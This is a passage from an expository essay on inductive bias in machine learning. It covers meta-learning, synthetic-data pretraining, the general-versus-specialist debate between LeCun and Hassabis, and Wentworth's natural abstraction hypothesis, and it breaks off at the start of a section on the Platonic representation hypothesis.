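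The remaining option is to justify the bias separately for each field, as Batterman and Woodward do for images. Such claims are easier to test. But Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat, because it offers no single principle that explains success everywhere, and the useful bias in some fields may not be a simplicity bias.

### Wilson's case for a familiar explanation

Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, defended a more optimistic view in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, he thinks three things are enough to reproduce what Zhang and colleagues saw: a flexible family of functions, a requirement that the learner fit the data, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit. The learner then has to choose a complicated function to fit random labels but can fit real labels with a simple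 one. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov reproduced Zhang's results in 2020 with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also combines flexibility with a preference for simple functions.

Goldblum and colleagues demonstrated the same combination in a much simpler learner. They fitted high-degree polynomials to noisy points, with a penalty on each coefficient that grew as the square of its term's degree. With few points, this learner did about as well as a low-degree polynomial or better, and with many points it matched a high-degree one. The soft preference for low degrees made it unnecessary to choose the degree in advance.

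Wilson also relies on a theorem, similar to the guarantee Goldblum and colleagues used for tables. If a trained network fits its data and compresses well, the theorem limits that network's error, without assuming that simple functions are more often true. It holds for any distribution of data, provided that the examples are drawn independently and the language for describing networks is fixed in advance.

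Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such guarantees are useful only when a compressible network fits the data, which is again an assumption about the problem. The proof also relies only on there being few short descriptions, so an equally small set of long descriptions, chosen before seeing the data, would have the same guarantee.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Compression can justify confidence in a particular network after training, but it doesn't explain why compressible networks so often fit real data. Goldblum's experiments are good evidence that they can fit many data sets, at least when the description language consists of ordinary code and standard networks. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this evidence but ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why.

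## Learning a bias from many tasks

Most of a trained language model's preference for simple sequences comes from its training text, so a learner can acquire a bias as well as start with one. Computer scientists call this meta-learning. The learner uses many tasks to find a bias that helps on the next one. Evolution is a slower form of it. Meta-learning can turn a weak, general bias into a strong, specific one, but it does not escape the regress described earlier.

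### Bags of marbles

In the standard example, from Goodman, someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. Normally she would learn little from a single marble, but she now expects every marble in that bag to be black. Her expectation rests on the belief that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour, which Goodman called an overhypothesis.

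Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a model that learns such beliefs. At the lowest level, it estimates the proportion of black marbles in each bag. At the next level, it estimates two numbers that describe the whole stack. β is the average proportion of black marbles, and α is small if bags tend to be uniform and large if every bag resembles the average. After one black marble from a new bag, the expected proportion of black marbles in that bag is

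(αβ + 1) / (α + 1).

With the typical starting values α = 1 and β = 1/2, the formula gives 0.75. Kemp and colleagues then gave the model 20 marbles from each of 20 bags, 10 with only black marbles and 10 with only white. The model inferred that α was close to zero, and its prediction for the new bag rose to 0.99, which is what the formula gives for α = 0.02. When the 20 bags instead contained between 10% and 40% black marbles, the model inferred a high α and a β of about 0.25, so one black marble hardly changed its prediction. A version that could not learn α and β predicted 0.75 in both cases.

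The model learns most about the stack of bags from a few marbles in each of many bags. With 64 marbles from uniform bags, the best arrangement is two from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 marbles from each of two bags shows a lot about those two but little about bags in general, and drawing one marble from each of 64 bags gives no information about uniformity.

Children seem to learn biases from similarly small samples. Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for four new categories of object, each with two examples that had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks, they showed the children an object from an unfamiliar category and asked which of three others belonged with it. The children chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment, against 33% for guessing. Children don't normally pass this test even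 at 19 months.

The model still starts with assumptions. Kemp and colleagues fixed its prior over α and β in advance and gave it "colour" and "shape" as features. They suggest adding levels until the top one is simple enough to be innate.

### Baxter's bound

How many tasks does a learner need before it can trust the bias it has learned? Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, gave an answer for biases that restrict the learner to a set of rules. The learner has a list of candidate sets and receives *n* tasks with *m* examples each. It looks for a set that contains a good rule for every task, though the rule can differ from task to task. With probability at least 1 − δ, each set's average error on future tasks, using the best rule for each, is at most ε above its average error on the training examples, provided that

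*n* ≥ (256/ε²) · ln(8*C*/δ)

and *m* is also large enough. *C* measures the variety of the candidate sets, and is at most their number. For 1,000 candidates, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 307,000 tasks. That many are enough, but far fewer may do. In an experiment with Peter Bartlett, Baxter trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it successfully to learn 2,600 others.

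Sharing a bias between tasks also reduces the number of examples each one needs. When the bias consists of features that a neural network computes from its inputs, this number grows in proportion to

*a* + *b*/*n*,

where *a* is the number needed by a learner that already has the right features, and *b* measures how hard the features are to find. If *a* is 50 and *b* is 10,000, a single task needs about 10,050 examples, while each of 100 related tasks needs only 150.

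Baxter's main assumption is that the training tasks and future tasks are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This is the usual assumption of statistical theory, applied to whole tasks instead of examples. Like the earlier bounds for single tasks, Baxter's bound does not guarantee that any of the candidate biases works well. It also applies only to the average error across tasks, so if that average is 2%, up to a tenth of future tasks could have an error of 20% or more.

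### Networks trained on invented tasks

Researchers can also choose a bias and use meta-learning to put it into a network. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, did this with TabPFN, a transformer that predicts missing entries in a column of a table. They trained it only on synthetic tables, which a program generated from randomly chosen rules. For each table, the network was given some complete rows and learned to predict the missing entries in others. Given a real table, it takes the complete rows as input and predicts the missing entries without further training.

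*From keypoints to classifications*, which applies TabPFN to the screening of posture, gives the formula that this training approximates. For a new row *x* and a set of complete rows *D*, the probability of the answer *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) ∝ ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, φ) *p*(*D* | φ) *p*(φ) dφ,

where φ is one possible way of generating a table. This is a weighted average like Solomonoff's, except that the designers choose the starting weights *p*(φ) when they write the program that invents the tables.

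On tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. Neural networks had previously done worse than decision trees on such data, so the learned bias made a large difference. The title of a 2026 study, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, indicates that the advantage is not universal.

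Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) used the same strategy for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They started from a Bayesian model whose prior favours certain kinds of grammar, generated many artificial languages from that prior, and trained a network's starting weights so that the network could learn each language quickly. It could then learn new artificial languages from a few examples, much as the Bayesian model can. It could also learn from millions of words of English, which would be impractical for the Bayesian model.

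In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning to answer Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that neural networks lack the human ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. They trained a standard transformer on many small tasks in which invented words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as repeating a circle three times. The meanings changed from task to task, so the network had to work them out from a few examples each time. On new tasks of this kind, both people and the network were right about 80% of the time. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, partly because its training included typical human errors.

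*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result with combinations of colours and animals. After meta-learning, a network gave good answers for combinations missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. These experiments show that a network can learn to combine parts correctly without a built-in grammar, but not that it would do so without practice tasks that reward the skill.

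### How many tasks are enough

A network trained on many tasks may have learned a general method or only those particular tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment to distinguish the two. Suppose a mango's rating is a weighted sum of eight measurements, plus noise, with different weights in each market. A transformer is given up to 16 mangoes from one market and predicts each rating from the earlier ones. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of markets used in training while keeping the total amount of training the same.

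They compared the network with two ideal predictors. One knows the weights used in all the training markets and assumes that any new market is one of these. It averages their predictions, and the influence of each market is proportional to

exp(−*S*/2σ²),

where *S* is the sum of that market's squared errors on the mangoes seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other predictor, known as ridge regression, allows any weights *w* and chooses those that minimise the squared errors plus σ²|*w*|².

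With up to about 64 training markets, the network behaved like the predictor based only on those markets, so it did well in them and badly in new ones. With more markets, it behaved more like ridge regression, which is the best possible method for new markets. The effect of further training on the same markets changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 markets. Above the threshold, more training made the network more like ridge regression, while somewhat below it, more training made the network less like ridge regression.

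This is surprising because the predictor based on the training markets always has the lowest possible training error, so a perfect learner would have imitated it however many markets there were. Raventós and colleagues suggest that something in the network or its training acts as an additional bias. In support of this, a standard penalty on large network weights lowered the threshold, and a smaller network had a lower threshold of between 2,048 and 4,096 markets. The threshold roughly doubled each time the problem was made harder by doubling the number of measurements, whereas the number of markets needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially.

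### Training on random programs

Each of these training sets reflects someone's expectations about the tasks. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to make the set as general as possible. They trained networks on the output of random computer programs so that the networks would approximate Solomonoff induction. Suppose 1,000 outputs in a large sample begin with 0101, and 900 of those continue with 0. A network that isn't given the programs minimises its log loss by giving 0 a probability of 90%. As the sample and the time allowed for each program grow without limit, these proportions approach Solomonoff's predictions.

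In practice, Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. The programs were written in a minimal language with seven instructions, and the networks trained on 64 million sequences. Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and all the networks did worse on the outputs of longer programs. The researchers then tested the networks on 15 kinds of algorithmic problem, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained on random programs were slightly more accurate than chance would explain, which is still evidence of transfer.

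Most short random programs do nothing interesting, so they are inefficient training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that some programs can be made more probable than others without losing universality, if every program keeps a positive probability and certain other conditions hold. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) use one network, the "generator", to learn which programs to favour. It writes programs, and a second network, the "learner", is trained to predict their output. Both start with random weights. The generator's training pool also includes mutated copies of its most successful programs, so the programs evolve as the learner improves.

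Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for a program if learning from the program's output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. A pattern that the learner has already mastered would hardly move the weights, and noise would move them in unrelated directions. If the generator were instead rewarded whenever the learner predicted badly, it could simply produce random symbols, which are always hard to predict and teach nothing.

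By round 512, the generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. A random sample of 164 million programs contained none of these. The researchers then tested the learner on real data without further training. As compute increased, its loss fell towards a floor, following a power law like those described earlier. The table compares the exponent with published values for networks trained directly on each kind of data.

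| Data | After self-play | After training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.066–0.145, depending on the format | 0.065–0.10 |
| Source code in C | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

For web text, ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. The exponents measure only the rate of improvement, not the level of performance. The floor is higher for self-play because no amount of self-play can teach a network the facts and vocabulary found in real text. But it can shorten later training. A network that began with self-play needed 421 million symbols of photographs to finish training, compared with 588 million for one that began with random weights, and the two ended with similar losses. These figures do not count the self-play itself.

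### What transfer from synthetic data shows

The learner in this experiment never trained on a photograph or a sentence, so whatever helped it predict them must have come from the programs, the network's design or the researchers' choices. Cowsik and colleagues attribute the improvement to patterns such as copying, recursion and hierarchical composition, which occur in many kinds of data. Networks trained on random programs without a generator improved much more slowly, which supports this explanation. The two setups differed only in how the programs were chosen, so the network's design can't explain the whole result.

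The network's design must still supply part of the bias. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same programs, so differences in how well they transferred came from the networks. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic problems, while LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, transferred best to sequences with a simpler statistical structure. With unlimited data and a large enough network, such differences would disappear, but real training never reaches that point. TabPFN has part of its bias built in. According to *Fast activity prediction of chemically modified siRNAs via structure-based energy calculations*, its design guarantees that the order of the rows and columns does not affect its predictions, which suits tables but would be a serious mistake for sentences.

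The programs have a bias of their own. In the language Cowsik and colleagues used, a program works on a row of memory cells and can raise or lower a number by one or move to the next cell, so sequences that change gradually have short programs. This may help with photographs and sound. They also used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tried several rewards before choosing one. They acknowledge that choosing settings with real data gave the networks a little information about that data.

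Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on sentences from random grammars. On text and code, these networks did better than those trained with self-play, but they did worse on images, music and speech, so self-play gave the broader bias. The experiments show that several kinds of real data share patterns with the output of short programs. But the largest of these networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and nobody has yet shown that the improvement continues in much larger ones.

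*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes an ideal version of this approach, in which the learner assigns probabilities to all possible distributions over programs and updates them as it meets new tasks. Like Solomonoff induction, this method is uncomputable.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

A learned bias can hurt performance when a new task is unlike the earlier ones. Transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed to generalise to sequences of 1,024. Lake and Baroni's network could combine familiar words in new ways, but it failed on tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentences than those in its training data. Large datasets can be a problem for TabPFN too. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* tested it on several antibody problems but left out one with 813,878 training examples,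 far more than TabPFN was designed to handle.

The harm depends on whether the learner gives the new task zero probability or only a low one. Suppose the model that has seen 20 uniform bags is given a bag that is half black and half white. After one black marble, it gives white a probability of 1%, so if the next marble is white, its log loss is 6.6 bits. For a model that had learned nothing from the earlier bags, the loss would be only 2 bits. But after those two marbles, both models estimate that the bag is half black. The predictor limited to 64 markets can't recover like this, because in a new market, more mangoes only raise the probability it gives to whichever of the 64 fits best.

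Real networks only approximate the ideal predictor for their training tasks, and this makes rare tasks riskier. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose average log loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the ideal. For a task that makes up a fraction *w* of the training distribution, they prove that the network's total squared error is at most about

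1.1 × [log₂(1/*w*) + η/*w*].

If η is 0.01, the limit for a task with a share of 1% is 8.4, compared with 7.3 for a perfect predictor. For a task with a share of one in a million, the limit is about 11,000, compared with 22 for a perfect predictor.

Li and Teng show with an example that errors of this size are possible. If a sequence's opening occurs once in a million times in training, and the network predicts the next 10,000 bits by tossing a coin, this adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss. That barely changes the training score, but on that sequence it adds 5,000 to the squared error. The result describes the worst case, and a real network may do much better on rare tasks. When the error is averaged over tasks in their training proportions, the extra error is only proportional to η.

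They also consider what happens when the mixture of tasks changes. If no task becomes more than *K* times as common as it was in training, the average error grows at most in proportion to log *K* + *K*η. Developers can therefore protect a rare but important kind of task by adding examples of it to the training data, which reduces *K*, but they have to know in advance which tasks will matter.

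## One general learner or many specialised ones

Developers who can't predict which tasks will matter may prefer one learner that copes with all of them to a separate specialist for each. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method is best on every problem, but a general learner can still be useful, because it doesn't have to solve every possible problem or be the best at the ones it does solve. Experiments are the way to find out how many methods people need in practice.

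### A contest between 179 methods

Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, tested 179 methods on 121 data sets, most of them from a public collection on subjects such as wine, mushrooms and credit applications. The best method overall was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each grown from a random part of the data. A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests to single measurements, such as whether a mango's softness is above 0.6.

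The random forest was the most accurate method on only 12 of the data sets, but on 102 of them it reached more than 90% of the best method's accuracy. Its accuracy averaged 82.0%. Picking the best of the 179 methods for each data set after seeing the results would have given an average of 86.9%, partly by luck, since some of the data sets are very small.

A method that ignores the measurements and always predicts the most common class averaged 49%. If all labellings were equally likely, it would do as well on unseen cases as the random forest. The random forest's lead of 33 percentage points shows that these problems are far from a uniform sample of possible problems, though people seldom publish data in which they expect no pattern.

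In *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (2016), Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey found mistakes in the contest. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had tuned many methods on cases that they later used for testing, and if a method crashed on a data set, they left that data set out of the method's average. On the data sets that all of the top eight methods could handle, the averages ranged from 80.8% to 81.8%, and a neural network came first by a negligible margin. The other seven were three versions of the random forest and four support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes. This comparison did not correct the tuning problem, but it undermines the claim that random forests are best. Several quite different methods still did about equally well.

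### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) draws a stronger conclusion from the history of artificial intelligence. He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a field into their programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back. As computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, namely search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones.

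The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go about twenty years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or symmetry, rather than the ideas themselves, even simple ones.

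Sutton's general methods still have biases, so the theorems do not contradict him. He mentions that modern vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are assumptions about images. More computing lets a learner examine more of the functions that fit its data, but it doesn't show which of them is true. He thinks that in the long run learning finds better biases than experts do. His evidence is a handful of famous successes, and he doesn't count the cases where expert knowledge continued to help.

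A general method can also produce specialised systems. Learning by self-play, for example, can produce one program that specialises in Go and another that specialises in chess. Sutton's history therefore supports general methods of learning, but it doesn't show that one trained system should do everything.

### Where standard networks fell behind

Neural networks were the obvious candidates for a general method, but for years they did worse than tree-based models on tabular data. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared the two on 45 data sets, mostly with 10,000 training rows or fewer. They used 20,000 hours of computing for tuning, and the tree-based models did better however much tuning the networks received.

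In one test of why tree-based models did better than neural networks, researchers smoothed the training labels so that similar cases had similar labels. The trees became much less accurate, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed. Apparently the networks had not been learning the irregular patterns that the smoothing removed. Suppose a stall gets its good mangoes on Tuesdays. A tree can isolate Tuesday by checking whether the day is after Monday and before Wednesday, while a network biased towards smooth functions tends to predict similar quality for all three days.

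Networks were also worse at handling irrelevant columns, which are common in real tables. A tree splits the data on one column at a time and can ignore the rest. The standard networks in the study mix all the columns from the start, so they don't benefit from each column having its own meaning. The choice of data may have exaggerated the trees' advantage, because Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded tables on which a simple linear rule did nearly as well as more flexible methods.

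In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the networks' preference for simple functions was to blame. They changed this preference by changing the activation function, as in the earlier experiments with tanh and ReLU, but let the data determine the function's shape. They built the function from about 50 connected straight segments. One procedure trained a network with the function held fixed, and another adjusted the function to improve the trained network's accuracy on other examples.

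The learned functions were hardly better than ReLU for classifying images. A search that started from ReLU ended close to a smooth variant that engineers already use. But when the network had to output a number on a scale instead of choosing one of ten classes, ReLU did worse and the learned functions helped. The images were the same in both cases, so the right bias depends on the form of the answer as well as the kind of data.

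On 16 tables, the learned functions closed the gap with decision trees, and the most accurate networks were complex on some tables and simple on others. The simplicity bias could also make a network rely on the wrong clue. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, both of which indicated the correct class. The ReLU network used only the digit. When they made the digit uninformative, the network did no better than chance, although the photograph still indicated the correct class.

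These networks were small and basic, and Teney and colleagues accept that the simplicity bias works well on average, which Goldblum's case for using one kind of network in many fields depends on. They also found that a bias can be too narrow. On 22 tasks that resemble arithmetic, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy. Networks with an activation function learned for just one of the tasks averaged 54.0% across all 22, and those with a function learned from all 22 together averaged 61.5%.

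### Tables in 2026

Neural networks now lead on tabular data, but only because researchers trained them for it. TabPFN began this approach by learning from synthetic tables. One version of its successor, described in *TabPFN-3* (2026), outperforms AutoGluon, an elaborate combination of methods tuned for four hours, in less than a tenth of the time. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google network with about 400 million weights, also trained only on synthetic tables. The paper compares 67 set-ups on the 51 data sets of the TabArena benchmark. The ratings in the table work like chess ratings, so a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten comparisons in eleven.

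| Method | Rating on 38 classification data sets | Rating on 13 numerical data sets |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM with a language model's help | 1,941 | 2,392 |
| TabFM alone | 1,769 | 2,055 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | 1,670 | 1,851 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,642 | 1,867 |
| Random forest, untuned | 1,000 | 1,000 |

No method that uses only trees is among the top twelve for either kind of task. But even the leading entry came first on only about 13 or 14 of the 38 classification data sets, and methods outside the top twelve came first on about six.

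TabFM can handle tables on many subjects without retraining, but it is still specialised, because it was trained only on tables and its design suits rows that can come in any order. The leading entry combines it with a general-purpose language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which writes code to prepare each data set, while TabFM makes the predictions.

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, found no overall winner among trees, ordinary networks and an earlier TabPFN. It used 3,030 data sets and ran every method with standard settings. That TabPFN was designed for at most 10,000 rows, so it was run on only 1,815 of the data sets. Jiang and colleagues did not test the newer networks that lead on TabArena, so their result is compatible with that lead. They discarded about a fifth of their candidate data sets as too easy or too hard. Benchmarks like this compare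 methods on problems that at least one method can partly solve, which is a very different set from all possible problems.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 two leading researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, at which people are terrible compared with machines.

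Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from, but he thought the brain was approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. With enough time, memory and data, he argued, the brain's architecture could therefore learn anything computable. He found it remarkable that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

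In LeCun and Manyika's conversation *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun argues that a completely general intelligence is impossible because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, any system can learn only "a small number of tasks" efficiently. He compares this to the fact that, under any measure of complexity, almost everything counts as random.

The theorems support a version of this claim. Suppose a learner must give yes-or-no answers for 1,000 unseen cases. Any learner gets at least 600 right on only about one in seven billion of the possible labellings. That is still about 10²⁹¹ labellings, which could include every problem anyone will ever meet. The share is also the same for every learner, so it can't show that people are more specialised than machines, or than some better mind. LeCun's chess example is relevant evidence that people are more specialised, but it doesn't depend on the theorems.

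Hassabis's claim about Turing machines also needs qualifying, because a system that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one from examples. By Putnam's diagonal argument, if a computer could simulate the brain, the brain could never learn to predict some computable patterns from examples alone, however much time and data it had. Hassabis's claim is more defensible if learning includes instruction, since a patient person with enough paper can follow the steps of any program.

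LeCun and Hassabis therefore agree on the theorems' main implication, that a learner's success depends on how well it matches its problems. They disagree about how wide the human range is and what to call it. LeCun told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day match people in all domains, but added, "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

### The case for specialists

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out a fuller argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems, whatever an ideal brain could do. They propose a different goal, a system that can adapt to surpass people at any human task and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure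 progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. Many people would call such a system general, so part of the disagreement is again about what "general" means.

Their practical advice is to build specialists. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, but much of their argument is about limited energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. The theorems would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy, and they don't imply that learning one task takes anything away from another.

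Whether one general learner does better than many specialised ones depends on how much the tasks share. Baxter showed that a learner that shares features between related tasks needs fewer examples of each. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, but point out that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other when one network learns them all. They add that some large models already send each query to a specialised part of the network. That weakens the contrast between one learner and many, because people use such a model as a single system even though it contains many specialised parts.

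They agree with Sutton that hand-built knowledge matters less as computing grows. They expect that future designers of protein-folding systems will need to know less about proteins but will still benefit from training a system specifically on them. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They allow that a general system might match a specialist if it develops specialised parts. This exception makes their prediction hard to test, because one could attribute any general system's success to such parts.

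General-purpose models have done well when measured by how quickly they learn new skills. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than a typical person. But those games rely on ideas about objects and space that people share, so the results are little evidence of how well the models would learn tasks far outside the human range.

Proteins would be a better test of the case for specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape. LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", but he also mentioned the hope that more generic models will follow.

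AlphaFold's success shows how well a specialist can do, but not that a general model with the same data and computing would do worse. To test that, researchers would have to train a specialist and a general model on the same proteins with the same amount of computing.

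## Whether shared biases lead learners to common abstractions

A specialist and a general model might predict proteins equally well and still describe them internally in different terms. Some researchers expect the opposite, that good learners will tend to form the same abstractions. An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information useful for many predictions and drops the rest. The argument for this has two premises:

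1. The world is orderly, so a few summaries are enough for most useful predictions.
2. Learners that predict well share a bias that suits this order.

The conclusion is that these learners form the same abstractions. There is good evidence for the first premise in many kinds of data. The second is less secure, since quite different methods have done about equally well on the same tables. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because two learners can make the same predictions from different summaries.

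### Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, put forward a version of the conclusion in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He hypothesised that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. He also hypothesised that a wide variety of learners will use approximately the same summaries of that information, and that these summaries are the concepts people use.

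*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) explains the reasoning with the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because noise wipes out the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. Physical influences are local, so information must pass through many steps to travel far, and only what every step copies faithfully survives. Such information exists in many places at once. For example, any small patch of a turning gear shows how fast the whole gear is turning, but reveals nothing about the motion of a single atom elsewhere in it. Wentworth therefore looks for natural abstractions in the information that many parts of a system share.

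### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which one learner's summary must be available to another. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to what they might observe in two parts of the world but explain these observations with different hidden quantities, or latents.

Suppose the two parts are the two crates in each delivery of mangoes. Every delivery contains a single variety, red or yellow, and the sizes of the mangoes vary at random. Alice's latent Λ is the variety. It satisfies two conditions:

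- Mediation: given the latent, the parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows the variety, the first crate tells her nothing more about the second.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines the latent, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Alice can find out the variety by opening either crate.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. To see why, suppose Bob's latent did not determine the variety. Given his latent, the crates are independent, so he would expect some deliveries to contain both a red crate and a yellow one. That never happens, so his latent must determine the variety.

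The converse also holds. Bob could use the full contents of either crate as his latent, since both choices satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers can be determined from either crate alone, which is the redundancy condition.

When the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, its conclusion still holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is unknown, with all values equally likely. Someone who sees one batch can usually tell which side came up more often in the other. Their uncertainty about that side averages 0.058 bits, compared with about 1 bit for someone who has seen neither batch. Knowing the coin's chance of heads therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that is.

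### Equal predictions from different categories

Many situations have no natural latent. Suppose each crate holds one mango, good and bad mangoes are equally common, and the two mangoes in a delivery match 90% of the time. An observer who sees one mango can't be certain whether the other is good, so no informative latent satisfies redundancy. The table gives three latents that satisfy mediation and predict exactly the same frequencies.

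| Learner | Latent | Relation to the mangoes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | The quality of the first mango | The second mango matches it 90% of the time |
| Bob | The quality of the second mango | The first mango matches it 90% of the time |
| Carol | Whether the harvest was good or bad | Each mango matches it 94.7% of the time |

Nobody could tell these learners apart by their predictions about mangoes, yet Alice and Bob classify one delivery in ten differently.

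The differences shrink as the crates get larger. If each crate holds 11 mangoes, and each mango still matches the harvest 94.7% of the time, the majority in a crate differs from the harvest only about eight times in a million. The harvest can then be inferred almost perfectly from either crate, so it is close to a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is similar. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be estimated from any sizeable portion of it, and distant portions are roughly independent once the temperature is known. The hypothesis is most plausible for large systems with many noisy parts, and less plausible where a learner has only a few observations.

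Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that Bob has the information in Alice's category, and he may never use it. If his latent is a list of every mango in the first crate, he could work out the variety from the list but might never group deliveries by variety. Similarly, someone who thinks in terms of "grue" can work out which emeralds are green if they also know the dates.

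### The 2023 critique

Chan and colleagues agreed that the world allows good summaries, but argued that Wentworth's mathematics did not yet support the claim that different learners share them. One problem is that information theory does not measure how hard information is to extract. For example, Bob could store the variety in encrypted form. His latent would then determine Alice's, but no practical computation could recover hers from his.

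The definitions also depend on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are either both near +10 or both near −10. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side they are on, so the information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, and then only the midpoint can be used to tell the side.

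Much of the theory at the time concerned information that survives over unlimited distances, but useful abstractions may not survive that far. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The theory also did not pick out separate concepts, since a learner could track a gear's speed and its temperature, or any of countless weighted mixtures of the two. Finally, no theorem showed that evolution or training leads learners to natural abstractions.

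Wentworth and Lorell's theorems apply to finite systems and allow for errors, so they avoid the objection about unlimited distances. But they still assume that the learners agree on how to divide the world, and they still don't account for the difficulty of translation. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument for why learners would adopt natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything the parts share, so a learner with limited capacity should tend to use it.

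### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Most of the evidence from real networks concerns a related proposal. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different designs, training objectives and data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and captions are two kinds of shadow cast by the same reality.

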